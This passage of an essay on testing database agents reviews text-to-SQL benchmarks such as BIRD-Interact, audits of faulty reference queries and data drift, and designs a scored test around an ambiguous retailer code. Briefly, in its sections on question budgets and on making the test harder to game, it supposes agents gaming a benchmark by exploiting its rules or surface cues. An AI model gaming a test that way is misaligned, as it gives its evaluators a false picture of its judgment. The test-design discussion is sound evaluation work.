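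The ability to weigh the probability of a mistake against its consequences seems more likely to carry over to a new company than the probabilities themselves. An agent trained on the retailer's failures might learn to check whether a code's meaning has changed before it deletes anything, which would be useful at any company. It would still have to estimate from the new company's records how likely the codes in a particular column are to have changed meaning.

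## Testing the judgment

A test of this judgment needs cases where the agent should infer, cases where it should ask and cases where it should abstain. It also has to separate good judgment from luck. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks do neither, because they pose answerable questions, give the agent nobody to ask and score only the final result. BIRD-Interact, which supplied the tasks for several of the experiments on asking, at least lets the agent ask a user questions.

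### How BIRD-Interact works

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with clear, solvable tasks and had 12 expert annotators make them unclear. The annotators made some requests vague, such as by asking about "elderly people" without giving an age, or left out a detail such as the number of decimal places. They also deleted entries from the documents that come with each database. In one task, the user asks about "urgent care". The original documents define urgent care by a score called AVS, and AVS by two other measures. The annotators removed the entry for AVS, so the agent can read the entries for urgent care and the two measures but can't connect them.

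For each planted ambiguity, the annotators stored the piece of the reference query that resolves it. They also checked that each task could be solved with the clarifications but not without them. The full benchmark has 600 tasks with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each, and 190 involve managing data instead of answering a question. A lite version has 300 tasks on simpler databases. Each task has a second request that follows from the first, and the agent completes the task only if it gets both right.

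A language model plays the user. If it simply received the reference query and answered questions, an agent could get the answer by asking for it. Huo and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. First, a model classifies the agent's question as one about a planted ambiguity, a reasonable one about another part of the reference query, or an improper request, such as one for the answer itself. Then a model writes a reply suited to that type, declining improper requests.

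They tested this on 2,100 questions that experts had labeled. When ordinary simulators should have declined, they failed to do so up to 67.4% of the time, depending on the model. The two-stage simulator's failure rate was as low as 2.7%. In another test, human experts played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the two-stage simulator correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with people, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator. That is encouraging, but a correlation across only seven models is imprecise.

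The agent also has a budget. In the conversational mode, it can ask three more questions than there are planted ambiguities, or about seven for a typical task. In the agentic mode, where it can also explore the database, every action uses part of a shared budget, and asking a question and submitting a query use the most. Those two still made up 61% of the models' actions, so the models explored relatively little.

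A limit on the number of questions is a weaker control than a penalty for each one, because in the conversational mode an agent with questions left over loses nothing by asking them. An agent that knew the formula for the limit could also use it to work out how many ambiguities to look for.

### What the scores mean

In 2025, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the full benchmark's tasks in the conversational mode and 17.00% in the agentic mode. It got the first request right more often, in 14.5% and 29.2% of tasks respectively. Poor questioning explains some of the failures. When Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two other models had obtained, it wrote correct queries more often.

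The newest results, from Li and colleagues (October 2026), suggest that asking for clarification is only part of the difficulty. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 every clarification in advance, it still solved only 171 of the 300 lite tasks and 225 of the 600 full ones. The remaining tasks may need SQL that is too hard for the model, or their reference queries may be wrong. A low score on the full benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at asking for clarification.

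Claude Opus 4.8 could solve 171 of the lite tasks when given full information. On those tasks, its accuracy was 74.3% when it could explore and ask questions, and 22.8% when it had to answer immediately. These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's, because GPT-5 was tested on all the tasks.

The software around a model can also affect its test score. *HarnessSQL* (2026), a study of training for database agents, reports that some existing models scored 0% on a small version of BIRD-Interact in an interactive setup they hadn't been trained for.

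BIRD-Interact includes tasks that change data. In the agentic mode, GPT-5 got the first request right in 58.4% of these data-management tasks and 15.6% of the others. Huo and colleagues attribute the gap to data-management operations following more standard patterns. But a wrong deletion and a wrong count lower the success rate equally, so it can't show whether an agent is more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

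The simulated user is also unrealistically reliable. Each planted ambiguity has exactly one clarification, taken from the reference query, so the user always knows the right answer. At the retailer, the manager doesn't know what C means, and the owner may remember only its current meaning. An agent that believes whatever it is told would therefore do badly there despite doing well on BIRD-Interact.

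Abstaining is never the right choice either, because every task can be solved with the clarifications. Every task also begins with an ambiguous request, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent asks needless questions when a request is clear. Other tests cover some of these cases. ABISS includes unanswerable questions, and CLARITY includes users who reply "I don't know".

A deleted document is also easier to notice than an outdated one. An agent that finds no entry for AVS may notice that something is missing. If the retailer's data dictionary still has the outdated definition of C as "closed", the agent finds the definition it was looking for and has less reason to question it.

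### Errors in the reference queries

BIRD-Interact's simulated user replies from the reference query, and most other text-to-SQL tests grade against one, so these tests are only as reliable as those queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used sets. They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of BIRD questions. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the Snowflake-hosted version of Spider 2.0, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%). The audit did not cover the other 426 examples in that set.

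In the audit, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each example by running small queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two of the researchers independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They upheld 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. They then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases. The new total includes 161 faulty examples that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev.

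Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. One example can have several, so the columns add up to more than the totals:

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the request | 77 | 37 | The request excludes the boundary values, but the query includes them |
| The annotators misunderstood the data or schema | 152 | 44 | The request is about the person who posted something, but the query finds people who edited it |
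| The annotators had wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | They took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten |
| The request is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | The request is for a doctor's diagnosis, and two tables have a `Diagnosis` column |
| **Examples with any error** | **263** | **76** | |

An example counts as faulty in these rates if the request is ambiguous or the output format is unclear, even if the reference query is a reasonable reading of the request. The rates therefore don't mean that more than half of the reference queries return wrong results. A few of the judgments are also strict. For instance, Jin and colleagues count it as an error to calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year.

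To measure how errors affected scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. Others moved by as many as nine places, and the average change was five. The agents' rankings on the original and corrected questions had a correlation of only 0.32.

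The changes in rank exaggerate the differences somewhat. One agent fell from fourth to 13th even though its accuracy rose slightly, because most of the others improved more. The corrections also made some questions clearer, so not every gain comes from fairer grading. CHESS gained credit for 26 questions, but for 14 of those, the researchers had changed the question or its background information as well as the reference query. Still, a company that chose an agent from the original ranking could easily have picked the wrong one.

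### What the annotators' mistakes show

The most common type of error, in about 58% of the faulty examples in both sets, is misreading a column, a mistake that data agents also make. The people who wrote these queries had time, documentation and access to the data, yet misreadings remained even after review. BIRD's creators had two people annotate each example independently and an expert review the result. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in one round of checking and another 5% in the next.

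In a case much like the retailer's, a database of California schools has a column called `rtype` that distinguishes schools from school districts. BIRD's documentation described the column as "unuseful", and several reference queries about schools leave it out. An AI agent running simple queries on the data helped the auditors notice that the documentation was wrong.

The annotators were outsiders to these databases, as a newly installed agent would be, so their mistakes are better evidence about capable newcomers than about a company's own staff. The category also includes errors other than misread meanings, such as queries that count the same row twice after joining tables, which is often carelessness. Even so, the mistakes are strong evidence that expertise in SQL doesn't protect people from misreading a schema. An agent that disagrees with a reference query may therefore have read the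 data correctly.

Scoring answers against a single reference query is a problem even when that query is correct. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in the BIRD benchmark that have two valid readings with different answers. Four models averaged 25% on these questions when only the benchmark's reading counted as correct, and 57% when either reading did. On such questions, the ordinary score mostly measures whether a model picks the same reading as the benchmark.

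*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a similar audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, attributes a third of the mismatched columns to the benchmark rather than the agent. The auditors deliberately kept the ambiguous descriptions, such as a football team's "2010 season", which could mean 2009–10, 2010–11 or the calendar year. They argue that agents should be tested on unclear requirements. That is reasonable if the agent can ask for clarification or the grader accepts every sensible reading, but otherwise the test rewards guessing.

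### When the test data change

A correct reference answer can also go out of date. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examined 32 cases in which the company's own results on Spider 2.0-Snow didn't exactly match the expected ones:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The data had changed since the benchmark's authors recorded the answer | 20 |
| The query relied on features that work differently in Snowflake's software | 5 |
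| The database was no longer available | 3 |
| The system's query was wrong | 4 |

Emergence AI is a vendor and benefits if people blame the benchmark for its system's misses, but it lists all 32 cases with a reason for each, so others can check them. It also released a modified benchmark with 524 of the original 547 tasks.

Most of the 20 changes weren't semantic drift. In one, the number of users rose from 465 to 467, and in another, the same rows came back in a different order. A few were closer to drift. Emergence AI mentions columns whose meaning or format had changed, such as one where city names had replaced postal codes. Anyone who used the old meaning would get a wrong answer from a column that still looked normal.

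Freezing the data makes a benchmark fair, because the same query gets the same score every time. But it also removes the changes a company's agent has to cope with. A good test would build some of those changes into the frozen data.

### Tests that plant changes

Zhang and colleagues built the closest public test by simulating the history of several companies. It has 256 tasks in five industries. In 64% of the tasks, a document or glossary contains an outdated version of a fact that the agent needs. Some companies also have old copies of tables alongside the current ones, and some codes are defined only in documents.

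Claude Opus 5.5 got 54.6% of the answers right when it had only the schema, 71.2% when it also had one relevant-looking document, and 88.8% when it could explore all the files. Another 5% or so were right except for their format. So a strong model can handle most of these complications if the explanation is written down somewhere.

Claude Opus 5.5 still failed one kind of task in all 12 runs. A coffee chain wanted to know how many customers were in its lowest loyalty tier as of August 21. On August 26, the chain had reassigned some customers and overwritten their old tiers, but a separate history table kept the earlier ones. The agent counted the current tiers every time and reported 880 customers instead of 826. In two of the runs, the history table appeared in the agent's search results, but the agent never queried it. The draft reference answer contained the same mistake, which the researchers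 caught because their simulator had logged every change, a major advantage of planting the changes oneself.

These tasks always require the agent to infer what the data means. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the data and documents can answer, and added details to any question with several valid readings. The agents had read-only access to the data and no user to ask.

Several other tests cover parts of the problem:

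- *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) has a series of 40 database questions with abbreviated column names and altered units. After question 20, a simulated migration adds a column of updated prices, `prc_v2`, to one table and leaves the old `prc` in place. The old column thus goes from holding current prices to holding outdated ones, with no change in its name. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) used the series to test how agents repair their notes, but its comparison of different models left the migration out.
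- *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) introduces StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments and email. The researchers changed the underlying data without telling the agent, to find out whether it would rely on outdated memories.
- *ChurnBench* tests whether an agent's stored facts are still current, but not whether a field has changed meaning.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), by contrast, uses a simulated warehouse that deliberately has no drift, no outdated tables that overlap with current ones and no totals that disagree. This is meant to isolate the skill of finding the right tables in a large, well-organized warehouse.

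No public test appears to give one code two meanings and also let the agent choose whether to infer, ask or abstain. A company that wants to test this judgment would have to build its own.

### Five versions of `status_cd`

The retailer's case can be the basis for such a test. The two tasks, counting the closed accounts for an internal slide and deleting them, stay the same in every version. Only the evidence about C changes. Another code, T, is always documented as "terminated", so the agent can always do part of either task. The manager has the authority to order the deletion, and no rule requires the retailer to keep the accounts.

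For each version, the test's authors create 100 copies of the retailer's records. All 100 look the same to the agent, but the hidden facts differ:

| Version | What the agent can find | What is true in the 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A current definition, approved by the owner, of C as "closed" on every row | The definition is right in all 100 |
| Undocumented but inferable | No definition, but customers stop ordering once their accounts have a C | C means "closed" in 95 and "paused" in 5 |
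| Drifted | A definition from 2018 of C as "closed", but many recent orders from newer C accounts | C changed meaning in 2019 in all 100. In 20, customers have also reopened a few old accounts, and nothing in the data shows which ones |
| Contradicted by a second table | `status_cd` and `active_flag` disagree about hundreds of accounts | `status_cd` is right in 60 and `active_flag` in 40 |
| Not resolvable | No definition, no order history, and a note that the owner has left and nobody else knows | C means "closed" in 50 and "current" in 50 |

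With the copies, the test designers know how confident the agent should be, as a percentage. In the second version, for instance, an agent that reads C as "closed" will be right 95% of the time, however confident it is.

The scoring uses the same values as the earlier decision rule. The test awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 4 for each question the agent asks, 5 for a wrong slide and 500 for a wrong deletion. Refusing the whole task earns nothing. The test also gives partial credit of 5 points for counting or deleting only the T accounts and explaining why. The count on the slide must be within 3% of the true number, but a deletion must be exact.

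The right act in each case is the one with the highest average over the 100 copies:

| Version | Slide | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Infer (10) | Infer (10) |
| Undocumented but inferable | Infer (9.25) | Ask (6) |
| Drifted | Infer that C changed meaning (10) | Ask (6) |
| Contradicted by a second table | Ask (6) | Ask (6) |
| Not resolvable | Abstain in part, and count only the T accounts (5) | Abstain in part, and delete only the T accounts (5) |

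In the second version, deleting without asking would average 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5 points. For the slide in the contradicted version, trusting `status_cd` would average 4 points and counting only the T accounts would earn 5, so asking the owner is only just worthwhile.

The exact point values don't matter much. The best acts stay the same if the penalty is between 0.75 and 5 points for a question and more than 90 for a wrong deletion. A company could also halve the penalty for a wrong slide when the agent states its mistaken assumption, without changing the best acts.

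### Scoring five kinds of agent

The table below shows how agents with different habits would do on average across the ten tasks. A question is needless if inferring or abstaining would have been better. Agents that ask are assumed to get a correct reply whenever the owner is available.

| Agent's habit | Fully correct results | Wrong results | Needless questions | Slide points | Deletion points |
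|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every C as "closed" | 61% | 39% | 0 | 20.75 | −944.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks | 80% | 0% | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| Infers for slides, asks before deletions | 80.5% | 9.5% | 2 | 35.75 | 25 |
| Chooses the right act each time | 79.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 40.25 | 33 |

The last three agents are almost tied on execution accuracy, which measures fully correct results. The agent with the best judgment scores slightly below one that follows a fixed rule, because the rule makes that agent guess on the unresolvable slide, and the guess is right half the time. Scoring mistakes by their severity puts the agents in a sensible order, because an agent that asks needlessly loses far fewer points than one that deletes current customers.

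The fixed rule, "infer when reading, ask when writing", does surprisingly well. It is a useful baseline because a company shouldn't pay for elaborate training that can't beat it. The slide and deletion scores need to stay separate, because a single wrong deletion would outweigh everything else in a combined score.

Luck could still distort the results if the test scored only what happened in each run. An agent that deletes without asking in the second version is right in 95 copies out of 100, so ten runs would show no mistake about 60% of the time. The test can avoid this by giving every such deletion its average score of −15.5 points, whether or not the agent was lucky in that copy. It can score a silent failure on the slide the same way.

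### Making the test harder to game

There should be at least two simulated users, and they should be less helpful than BIRD-Interact's. The manager knows what the deletion is for but nothing about the codes, and replies "that sounds right" to any suggestion about C. The owner knows the codes but answers only the question asked. In the drifted version, the owner mentions the migration only if the agent asks whether C has ever meant anything else. An agent that asks the wrong person or the wrong question loses 4 points and still doesn't know enough to delete anything.

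Test designers should also change the names and codes from one run to the next. Otherwise, an agent could learn to ask whenever it sees a column called `status_cd`. In some runs, the code for "closed" should be a letter unrelated to the word, so that the agent can't assume C means "closed".

The test data must contain rows that expose a wrong query. Jin and colleagues had to add such rows to the databases for six of their 100 questions. For one question, a column stored lap times as text, so sorting it could put the times in the wrong order, but the data didn't reveal the mistake until they added a lap of just over 11 minutes. On the retailer's four sample accounts, `active_flag` gives the right count from the wrong accounts. The test therefore needs more rows, and for the deletion it should compare the accounts themselves, not just the count.

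Finally, people who haven't seen the intended answers should work through each version. Xu and colleagues started with 307 sets of test requests that had passed automatic checks and review by two language models, but kept only 232 after two of the researchers went through them by hand.
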